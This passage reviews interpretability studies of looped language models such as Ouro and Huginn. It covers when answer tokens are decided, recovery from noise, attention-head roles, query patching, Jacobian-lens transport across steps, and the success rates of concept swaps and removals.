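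In six of the eight models, the first step decided 76 to 89% of answer tokens on average. LoopUS decided nearly all of its tokens by step 2. Only Huginn decided gradually, taking 8 to 11 steps to reach 90% of its tokens. This agrees with where its probes stopped improving in Blayney and colleagues' experiments.

The later steps may still be needed despite these figures. Many tokens in a written answer are easy to predict from the words before them, and an average over all tokens hides the few that need more computation. The text also came from runs that used every step. If each token had an independent 80% chance of being decided at step 1, a model that stopped there would reproduce a 20-token sentence about 1% of the time. Olszowiec and colleagues did not test generation with fewer steps.

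Later steps also change the predicted probabilities, as well as the top token. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88% of the total change in these probabilities came after the decision, mostly as the chosen token became more probable. On prompts that stated the answer outright, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer in the last layer of the block rose 16-fold within two steps, from well below the level of evenly spread attention to about twice that level.

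Problem difficulty had little effect on these results. The number of changes in the top prediction differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. Huginn was a partial exception on arithmetic, where its top prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

### Whether the last step predicts best

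Olszowiec and colleagues tested this on prompt tokens, where the correct next token is known. The base Ouro models did best at step 3 or 4 and declined at steps 5 and 6. Their developers trained them with four steps, so the decline mainly shows that they don't extrapolate beyond that number. Re-read models improved and then levelled off, with Huginn gaining by far the most.

The Thinking models did best at step 1 or 2 on most datasets, within the range of steps used in training. Their later steps changed more first guesses from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This doesn't show that later steps harm the models' own answers, because reasoning training doesn't reward predicting someone else's question.

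For 3 to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier step made the right prediction but the last step didn't. A majority vote over the steps never beat the best single step, so using those earlier predictions would require a way to tell which step is right.

### Recovery from noise

Olszowiec and colleagues also disturbed the state from which the loop starts. They added random noise $\eta$, scaled to the size of the starting state $u$:

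$$\tilde u = u + \alpha\,\|u\|\,\frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the Ouro models still wrote fluent and relevant text. At $\alpha = 4$, every carry model produced broken or unrelated text that shared at most 4% of its words with the undisturbed answer. The re-read models' text had 53 to 78% overlap with the undisturbed answer at $\alpha = 4$ and 39 to 77% at $\alpha = 50$.

In a carry loop, the starting state is the encoded prompt, so strong noise added to it destroys the only copy. A re-read loop starts from random numbers and receives the encoded prompt at every step, and the noise never touched that prompt. The experiment therefore shows where each model stores its prompt. Comparing how well the loops correct errors would require disturbing the encoded prompt in both, or disturbing the state halfway through.

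The group also reports that the average difference between noisy and clean states grew nine- to tenfold over the loop in LoopUS, stayed about the same in Ouro and shrank slightly in the re-read models. These averages don't measure how quickly the loop itself corrects an error, because they compare answer tokens position by position even after the two runs' texts diverge.

All of LoopUS's states settled because its loop contains a smoothing mechanism, yet the model was as fragile as Ouro. Settling therefore does not make a model robust, since a state can settle in the wrong place if the prompt has been lost.

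Comparing Ouro with Huginn can't isolate the effect of input injection, because the two designs also differ in their outer layers and starting state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) changes an Ouro-style model into a Huginn-style one in controlled stages. The clearest gains in benchmark scores came from placing the loop between a separate prelude and coda, but benchmark gains don't show which difference matters for noise.

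### Whether attention heads change roles

Olszowiec and colleagues tested whether heads change roles from step to step by describing each head in the block's last layer with eight statistics, such as how much it attends to the first token, to the previous token or to distant text. They divided how much a head's statistics changed across steps by the typical difference between heads. A ratio of 0 means the head's role is fixed, and a ratio near 1 means the head differs from itself across steps about as much as it differs from other heads.

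The ratios ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B, and about half of the movement was common to all heads. The researchers concluded that heads keep their roles. This fits Blayney and colleagues' finding, which covered every layer of the block, that attention patterns repeat.

Both findings are compatible with Wu and colleagues' experiments, in which the same heads in Ouro looked up different facts depending on the state, because a head can keep the same style of attention while looking up different things. For example, a head that reads one fact at step 1 and a different fact at step 2, each about 30 tokens back, has nearly the same statistics at both steps. The eight statistics also overlap so much that they provide only about two independent measurements. They are good evidence that a head which attends locally at one step keeps doing so, but they can't show that it contributes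 the same information.

### Moving queries between steps

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) directly tested the queries that attention uses at different steps. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then reads values from the tokens that match. In a looped model, a researcher can insert the query that a head computes at step 3 into the same head at step 1, because both steps use the same weights. In an ordinary transformer, the researcher would have to search for a suitable pair of layers.

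The prompts listed which of four people had which box and which colour each box contained. Answering "What color is in Bob's box?" takes two facts. After step 1, Ouro-1.4B chose the right colour out of four in 58% of cases and Ouro-2.6B in 65%. After step 3, the figures were 94% and 99.5%. The models almost always answered questions that needed only one fact correctly from the start. Most tokens are decided at step 1, but those that require two facts are often exceptions.

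Mu and Wang then took questions that each model got wrong after step 1 but right after step 3. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced the queries in all heads and layers of step 1 with those from step 3. This corrected 90% of the errors in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

The late queries more often specify which box to look up than which colour to output. The researchers tested this by moving queries from one prompt into another about the same person, who had a different box in each. The smaller model output the colour that the second prompt gave for the first prompt's box in 45% of cases, and the larger model did so in 48%. They output the first prompt's own answer in only 13% and 8% of cases, respectively. Many other answers followed the position of a line in the list, especially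 in the larger model, so the queries may carry a mixture of box and position information.

This effect is clearest on the artificial prompts. On natural questions it was smaller in Ouro-2.6B and absent in Ouro-1.4B. Even on the artificial prompts, Ouro-1.4B showed an improvement only when the researchers ranked the four colours, because its first step doesn't generate a colour at all. Mu and Wang also found that freezing the keys and values at step 1 removed much of the normal improvement, so the queries are only part of the mechanism.

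### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Mu and Wang's experiment resembles circuit analysis, but it replaces queries in every head and layer at once, so it doesn't isolate a small subgraph. Wu and colleagues came closer to doing so with their fine-tuned Ouro. Restoring the outputs of 16 selected heads repaired all 249 answers that a patch had broken, while restoring those of 16 neighbouring heads repaired none. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published circuit search over the full unrolled graph of a released looped language model.

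There also appears to be no published sparse autoencoder trained on a released looped language model. Young's dictionaries are for models that are recurrent in time. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one dictionary for four different language models of about a billion parameters, but it doesn't test whether one dictionary works for several steps of the same model.

The fixed-point measurements show that states settle in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, so a dictionary trained on a layer at one late step should work for that layer at the next step. Each layer has its own fixed point, however, so the same dictionary may not suit the next layer in the block. Transfer is harder to predict for early steps and for Ouro, whose states drift. A simple test would be to train a dictionary on one step's states and measure its mean reconstruction error on the states from other steps. If the error is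 high, a compromise would be to give each step its own maps into and out of a common dictionary, as *SharedSAE* does for each model.

Even good reconstruction would not show that a direction means the same thing at every step. In Ouro, the early layers of a step move the state away from a form that the output matrix can decode. A direction that promotes a word at the end of one step might therefore have a different effect in the middle of the next. To test this, researchers would have to change the same dictionary entry at each step and compare the effects on the output.

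## A complete feedforward toolkit run on unrolled language models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a set of tools and experiments for standard transformers, built around the Jacobian lens. Two months later, Wang and Reid ran the whole set on unrolled versions of Ouro-2.6B and Huginn and, for comparison, on Qwen3.6-27B, a feedforward model with 64 separate layers. They ran Huginn for 16 steps, which gives it 68 virtual layers, about as many layers as Qwen has. Unlike the logit-lens studies of these models, their experiments fit maps from one virtual layer to another and use those maps to change what the model computes.

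### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether language models have something like a global workspace. In the theory of consciousness, this is a limited-capacity store whose contents many processes can use and the person can report. The researchers found a band of middle layers where the lens detects concepts that the model hasn't written. Changing those concepts changes the model's answers. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* gives an example in which Claude has to work out how many legs an animal has. Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Wang and Reid use the experiments only to describe how the models work and make no claim about consciousness.

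The lens reads a state $h_v$ by multiplying it by $J_{v \to t}$, the average derivative of the state at a target layer $t$ with respect to $h_v$, and converting the result to tokens. The same map gives a direction for changing the state. If $u$ is the output vector of a token, a small change $\delta$ at layer $v$ changes the token's score by an average of

$$u \cdot (J_{v \to t}\,\delta) = (J_{v \to t}^\top u) \cdot \delta$$

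For a given size of $\delta$, the score rises most when $\delta$ points along $J_{v \to t}^\top u$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that averaging over contexts preserves this property, because the score is linear in the target state. The token's lens direction $d$ is this vector scaled to length 1. Adding $\alpha d$ to a state injects the concept, and replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ removes it. A swap moves the state's component along one token's direction to another token's direction.

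Averaging also makes the lens weaker at greater distances from the target. Suppose each layer reverses some direction on one prompt in ten, independently of the other layers, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On any single prompt, a change along this direction reaches the target at full strength. But the average derivative shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per layer, so only 11% is left after ten layers. Averaging doesn't weaken a direction that every layer transforms the same way on all prompts.

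Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. They write the strength with which the lens responds to a direction $w$ as

$$\|Jw\| = a(w)\,\rho_\tau(w)\,\rho_c(w)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effect agrees across later token positions and across contexts. The lens therefore favours directions with large and consistent effects. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that such directions may account for any share of the variation in the states, including almost none of it.

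### The adapter and three silent failures

Software that records a model's activations usually gives each layer a hook, which is a function that runs whenever the layer runs. In a looped model, the same layer runs several times per forward pass, so a standard recorder overwrites all of that layer's activations except those from the last run.

Wang and Reid wrote an adapter that replaces the model's list of layers with one stand-in for each virtual layer. Each stand-in responds only to its own execution of the physical layer. With steps and layers counted from 0, layer $\ell$ of step $s$ gets the number

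$$v = 48s + \ell \quad \text{(Ouro-2.6B)}, \qquad v = 2 + 4s + \ell \quad \text{(Huginn's block)}$$

The eleventh layer of Ouro's third step is therefore virtual layer 106. The original lens-fitting code runs unchanged on the model as a deep feedforward stack. It differentiates through the tied weights and everything between the steps, so each prompt's derivatives are exact for the unrolled graph. For all three models, the researchers averaged these derivatives over the same 1,000 Wikipedia prompts of 128 tokens each.

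Three problems could have corrupted the results without raising an error. First, Huginn's code splits its steps into a phase without gradients and a phase with them. If the user passes a single number for the step count, the code puts every step in the phase without gradients, and every derivative through the loop is exactly zero. These zeros could easily be mistaken for evidence that the steps don't influence each other. Wang and Reid avoided the problem by requesting zero steps without gradients and 16 with them.

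Huginn's random starting state was another problem, because without a fixed seed the lens would average over different computations of the same prompt. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) solved the same problem by deriving the seed from the prompt's tokens. They note that this changes the model's default behaviour, so their results apply to a deterministic variant of Huginn. The same qualification applies to Wang and Reid's results.

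The third was gradient checkpointing. When it reruns parts of the forward pass, the hooks run again too and make the adapter's execution count wrong, so checkpointing had to stay off.

To catch such errors, the researchers checked that the derivatives were nonzero at every step and that repeated runs agreed to the last bit. They also checked that each execution of a layer produced its own activations and that the last virtual state matched the model's output exactly.

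### Why one lens was not enough

A lens on a feedforward model usually targets the final layer. On Ouro, a lens with this target returned only punctuation throughout the first three steps, and on Huginn it worked only for about the last two steps. To test whether the earlier steps contained anything readable, Wang and Reid fitted more lenses with nearer targets, using the end of every step in Ouro, and the ends of steps 4, 8 and 12 and the coda in Huginn.

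The new lenses revealed content that the first one had missed. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which never mentions Italy, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in Ouro's first step and "Italy" from the second step onwards. For an easy question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top token by the end of step 1. For 47 + 38, the answer settled only in step 4, although the state at the end of step 2 already gave "eighty".

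Uneven spacing between the targets caused another error. With four targets for Huginn, the number of readable words seemed to grow from step to step, as if the model were accumulating content, but the later states were also closer to their targets. When Wang and Reid added a target at the end of every step, the growth through the middle of the loop disappeared. On a prompt about what the largest land animal eats, the count was 21 in the first step's window, levelled off at 86 to 108 in the middle of the loop and rose to 343 in the coda. Every virtual layer had some readable words with the full set of targets, including the 32 that had none with only four.

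### Transport across Ouro's step boundaries

The lens maps weaken with distance in all three models. In Ouro, the average map has a norm of 1.24 one layer before its target, on a scale where a map that leaves the state unchanged has norm 1. At distances longer than one step, the norm falls to between 0.13 and 0.3. Qwen's map over 39 layers has a norm of 0.46, and its prediction matches the model's top token only 2% of the time. The same map still carries specific concepts, so in addition to measuring how well each map reproduced the whole state, Wang and Reid tested whether it preserved "Italy" in the boot riddle.

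| Map | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity of states | Carries "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to final layer | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of a step to its own end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of step 2 to middle of step 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The map across Ouro's boundary reproduces the overall state better than Qwen's map does, but it loses the concept. Wang and Reid attribute this to deep supervision, which makes each step end in a state that the output matrix can decode. The next step then has to convert that state back, and because the conversion isn't linear, an average linear map can't reproduce it.

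They describe the concept as destroyed at the boundary and derived again by the next step. That wording is too strong if it means the information is gone. Ouro has no input injection, so the states at the end of step 2 must contain, in some form, everything step 3 needs to find Italy again. The test also uses only one riddle, and the maps that cross the boundary are longer than those within a step. Qwen's 39-layer map is some evidence that distance alone isn't the cause, but Qwen is a different and much larger model.

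A second test splits a long map at an intermediate layer $w$. By the chain rule, the derivative from $v$ to $t$ on a single prompt is the product of the derivatives for the two parts. This doesn't have to hold for averages over prompts. If both parts multiply a direction by 1 on half the prompts and by $-1$ on the other half, the whole map always multiplies it by 1, but each part averages to 0. Wang and Reid measured the cosine similarity between the whole map $J_{v \to t}$ and the product $J_{w \to t}\,J_{v \to w}$. It was 0.94 to 1.00 for cuts at the ends of Ouro's steps, 0.69 to 0.95 in Qwen and 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn.

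This means one can fit a lens for each of Ouro's steps separately, using only enough memory for one step, and multiply the results to get a longer lens. In Huginn, longer lenses have to be fitted end to end. Wang and Reid also conclude that each of Ouro's steps passes a self-contained summary to the next. But in all three models, the states of all tokens at the cut determine the rest of the computation, together with the injected prompt in Huginn. The test shows how the derivatives on either side of the cut vary together across prompts, but it doesn't measure how much information crosses the cut.

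### Huginn's short range

Each of Huginn's lenses works only for the one or two steps before its target. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" was the top token at steps 2 and 3 with the lens for step 4, at step 7 with the lens for step 8, at steps 10 and 11 with the lens for step 12, and at steps 14 and 15 with the final lens. All these lenses were applied to the same forward pass, so the answer was present from step 2 or 3 until the end.

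The state could have been storing the answer, or the loop could have been computing it again from the prompt, which Huginn injects at every step. Wang and Reid first tested this by weakening the injected prompt from some step onwards. With the injection at 75% of its normal strength, the model kept its prediction on at least seven of eight prompts. At 25% or less, it kept none, even when the change affected only the last four steps. When they removed the injection after half the steps, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 in one step and then to about 40,000, chance level.

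This doesn't quite show that the state can't store an answer, because the block never ran without the prompt in training, so removing the prompt might disrupt everything the block does. The researchers' other test avoids this problem by replacing the injected prompt with one that differs by a single word. They swapped three pairs of prompts in both directions, at various steps as late as step 12. In all 30 cases, the model gave the answer to the new prompt. The old answer faded within about two steps, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

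A contraction would behave the same way. The scalar block $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ settles at 2 if its input stays at 1. If the input then changes to 2, the state moves through 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875 towards its new fixed point of 4. It had stayed at 2 only because the input stayed at 1. Most of Huginn's states also settle at a fixed point, so it isn't surprising that a new prompt replaces the old content. The swap shows that the current prompt overrides the state when the two conflict. Wang and Reid leave it to future training experiments to test whether a looped model could be trained to hold content without repeated input.

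*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* locates this behaviour more precisely by measuring how much small disturbances grow or shrink as they pass through each part of the loop. In Huginn, nearly all the growth and shrinkage that cancel each other out occur in the layer that injects the prompt and the first layer of the block, while in Ouro they are spread over 25 components.

### A deeper transformer or a repeated programme

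A looped model can be viewed as a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights, or as one programme run repeatedly. Wang and Reid derived a prediction about the lens maps from each view. If only depth matters, maps from the same physical layer at different steps should be no more alike than other maps. If the model repeats one programme, the maps should also repeat from step to step.

They first compared the maps from Ouro's virtual layers to the final output. Maps from the same physical layer at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 for all pairs of virtual layers. This supports viewing the unrolled model as a deeper transformer. The two averages aren't quite comparable, though, because similarity falls with distance, and executions of the same layer are 80 virtual layers apart on average, compared with about 64 for all pairs. The better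 evidence is that similarity fell smoothly with distance, with no peaks at 48, 96 or 144 layers, where the weights repeat.

They then gave each step its own target and compared maps that start equally far from their targets. In Ouro, the similarity across steps was 0.885, reaching 0.988 between steps 3 and 4, compared with 0.716 for maps at different distances from their targets. In Huginn, maps towards the ends of steps 8 and 12 had a similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when one of them was shifted by a single step. These results support the view that the models run a repeated programme.

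Both sets of results can hold because the maps multiply. Suppose that the block has two layers whose derivatives are $P$ and $Q$ at every step. The map from the start of any step to the end of the same step is then $QP$. From the starts of four successive steps to the end of the last one, the maps are

$$(QP)^4, \quad (QP)^3, \quad (QP)^2, \quad QP$$

The same layer affects the final output differently at each step, even though every step applies the same function to its input.

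Shared weights alone don't make $P$ and $Q$ the same at every step, because a layer's derivative also depends on the state it receives. Ouro also shares its weights exactly, but its maps agree less well than Huginn's. Huginn's maps probably agree almost perfectly because its state has nearly settled by step 8, and once the state stops changing, the block's derivatives do too. Wang and Reid conclude that a lens fitted at one of Huginn's steps works at all the others, so researchers need to fit only one. The figure of 0.9991 supports this for steps 8 and 12. The first few steps are worth checking separately because the state is still changing then.

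### Gradients of the separate copies

The study of Huginn and Ouro's caches by Lu and colleagues also put an unrolled network to use. They wanted to know how errors add up when one rounds a shared weight to fewer bits and the model then uses it at every step. They gave each step its own copy of the weight, so that a single backward pass produced a separate gradient $g_t$ for each copy. If $\Delta W_i$ is the rounding error in weight $i$, their measure is

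$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(\sum_t g_{t,i})^2\big]\,\Delta W_i^2}{\sum_t \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[g_{t,i}^2\big]\,\Delta W_i^2}$$

The numerator adds the copies' gradients before squaring, which is correct for tied weights. The denominator treats the copies as separate weights. The ratio is near 1 if the gradients are unrelated and equals the number of steps if they are identical. In the scalar example with gradients of 0, 0.5 and 0.3, the ratio is $0.64/0.34 \approx 1.9$ out of a possible 3.

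In Ouro-1.4B, $\kappa$ was about 1.3 out of 4. In Huginn with 32 steps, it was about 2.7. A tool that treated the copies as separate layers would therefore miss roughly a quarter of this measure in Ouro and more than 60% in Huginn. So the terms pairing different steps matter in real looped models, as they did in the scalar example, but $\kappa$ doesn't measure how large the effect would be for influence functions, which use the inverse of the full curvature matrix.

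### Swapping a concept at one step or several

Wang and Reid's main causal experiment used questions whose answers depend on an intermediate concept. If the intermediate concept is France, swapping in China should change the capital the model names from Paris to Beijing. They made the swap at every token and at every layer in the middle band of the chosen steps. The 192 trials covered countries, months, animals and numbers, with 48 each. A trial succeeded if the model gave the answer that fits the new concept.

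In Qwen, 42% of the swaps succeeded, close to the 40% that Gurnee and colleagues reported for their model. In Huginn, a window is the group of virtual layers before a lens's target. The table leaves out number swaps, none of which worked on either looped model.

| Model | Where the swap applied | All, of 192 | Countries, of 48 | Months, of 48 | Animals, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | steps 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 33 | 16 | 24 |
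| Ouro | step 2 only | 40 (21%) | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| Ouro | step 4 only | 48 (25%) | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Ouro | steps 2, 3 and 4, double strength | 14 (7%) | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Huginn | last three windows | 25 (13%) | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Huginn | last window only | 25 (13%) | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Huginn | second-to-last window only | 5 (3%) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Swapping at Ouro's third step alone succeeded in 29% of trials. To see why single-step swaps failed, Wang and Reid tracked the ranks of both answers at the end of each step. After a failed swap at step 2, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7, but the later steps undid the edit. By the end of step 4, the new answer had fallen to 44 and the original answer had returned to first place. After a failed swap at step 4, the new answer reached only rank 11, because the original answer was already well established and no steps remained to displace it.

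They conclude that an edit to Ouro must cover every remaining step, but how many steps it has to cover depends on the concept. Covering them all matters for months and animals but hardly for countries, where a swap at step 2 worked 31 times and a swap at all three steps 33 times. The lens directions for different countries are also easier to tell apart than those for different months, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36 instead of 0.67. Doubling the strength of the edit made nearly all the swaps fail, so the advantage of editing three steps doesn't come just from a stronger edit.

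Huginn's results were the same whether the researchers edited three windows or only the last. Their explanation is that a lens direction is meaningful only near its own target. Another possible explanation is that an edit in the second-to-last window takes effect there but disappears when the loop computes the original concept again from the injected prompt. Huginn's low success rate is also hard to interpret, because it answered only 28 of 64 questions correctly without any edit, compared with 42 for Ouro.

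When a swap at one layer of Ouro has no effect, the reason may only be that later steps undid the change. On an ordinary transformer, a researcher might take the same result to mean that the model doesn't use the concept at that layer. Unrolling lets researchers edit one virtual layer at a time, but an experiment designed around single layers can miss what the block does.

### Removing one direction or ten

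Removing a concept produced the same pattern at first. The researchers took questions that each model answered correctly and removed the lens direction of the concept the question was about. They then repeated the experiment with the ten token directions that together best reconstructed the state at each layer and token position in an unedited run. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed correct.

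| Directions removed | Where | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | everywhere | 72 | 71 | 61 |
| One concept | early only | – | 100 | 100 |
| One concept | last only | – | 76 | 61 |
| Ten best | everywhere | 64 | 0 | 4 |
| Ten best | early only | – | 14 | 96 |
| Ten best | last only | – | 0 | 0 |
| Ten random tokens | everywhere | 97 | 88 | 93 |

"Everywhere" means all the layers used in the swaps for each model. "Early" means step 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last window in Huginn. "Last" means step 4 in Ouro and the last window in Huginn. The percentages come from 36 questions for Qwen, 42 for Ouro and 28 for Huginn.

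Removing ten directions from Ouro's second step left only 6 of 42 answers correct. Removing one direction from the same step changed no answers, so that test alone would wrongly suggest that the step doesn't matter. The later steps can apparently restore one missing concept, but not a larger part of the state. In Huginn, even the wider removal did almost nothing in the second-to-last window, because the prompt lets Huginn rebuild much more than Ouro can.

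The single direction belongs to a concept the researchers chose, whereas the ten directions are the most prominent in the state and may include the answer's own direction. Removing only the answer's direction everywhere left 19% of Ouro's answers correct and none of Huginn's. The random control removes the same number of directions but probably much less of the state. A control that removed an equally large part of the state would better test whether the ten directions are special. The main lesson doesn't depend on that control, because removing the ten directions shows that Ouro's second step matters for these answers.

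### Reporting a concept

In another experiment, the researchers used the lens directions to replace a word the model was about to output with a different one. The new word appeared among the model's top five predictions in 98% of trials for Huginn, 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen.

In the second experiment, they injected a concept unrelated to anything the model was computing and asked the model what it was thinking of. At the strongest setting, the injected concept became Ouro's top answer in 31% of trials. None of 97 concepts reached the top 100 in Huginn, and the best rank in Qwen was 173. For the concept "lightning", increasing the injection strength moved the word from rank 7,524 to 8 in Ouro, from 10,533 to 189 in Qwen, and from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

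Wang and Reid propose that deep supervision explains the difference, because Ouro is the only one of the three models trained with it. This is plausible, but Ouro is also the only one that loops its whole stack, and it was trained on different data. Huginn's repeated prompt could also erase an injected concept before the model can report it. Testing the explanation would require two models that differ only in deep supervision.

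### Limits of the comparison

Wang and Reid tested one pretrained model of each kind, Ouro and Huginn, which differ in input injection, supervision, size and training. Results throughout the study therefore describe these two models well but can't show which design choice causes a difference between them. Wang and Reid also ran Huginn only with 16 steps.

They repeated everything on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version of Ouro trained further on about 8.3 million reasoning examples. Swaps succeeded in 35% of trials across steps 2 to 4 and in 17% at step 2 alone. Removing one direction at step 2 left 97% of answers correct, and removing ten left 11%. The injected concept again became the top answer in 31% of trials. The main results are stable under further training, but this model started from the same weights, so it isn't an independent test of the architecture. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop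 Transformer Dynamics* measured the growth of disturbances in eight checkpoints from Huginn's training and found that the model's stability appears early and persists.

The lens also misses some of what a model holds. When the researchers asked the models to remember a list of four 20-word blocks, the lens found on average 2.4 words in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in Qwen, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had reported about 25 for their model. Another way of reading the same lens directions roughly doubled the counts for the looped models and nearly tripled Qwen's. The counts depend too much on the method to be measurements of the models' memory.

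The lens is averaged over Wikipedia text and stays the same for every prompt, so it detects content along a direction that usually affects the output, even when the model isn't using that content. It misses content stored along directions that rarely affect the output in ordinary text, or that affect it differently each time. Wang and Reid's explanation, that the lens misses content that isn't influencing the next token, is therefore slightly too broad. If a model stored words it isn't using in a separate form, the lens would miss them, but a trained probe might still find them because it doesn't depend on the output.

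As of October 2026, Wang and Reid's work on looped models appears to have no outside replication or published reply. Their code includes 232 checks that recompute the reported numbers from the stored results, which can catch copying errors but not flaws in the experiments. Evidence on the lens is mixed. Their results on Qwen reproduce part of the original study, including the success rate for swaps, but fall far short of it on the memory test. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the method failed on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Its author had checked the derivatives against the effects of small changes to the actual network, and the two agreed to within about one part in a million. The same check would work on an unrolled looped model, one virtual layer at a time.
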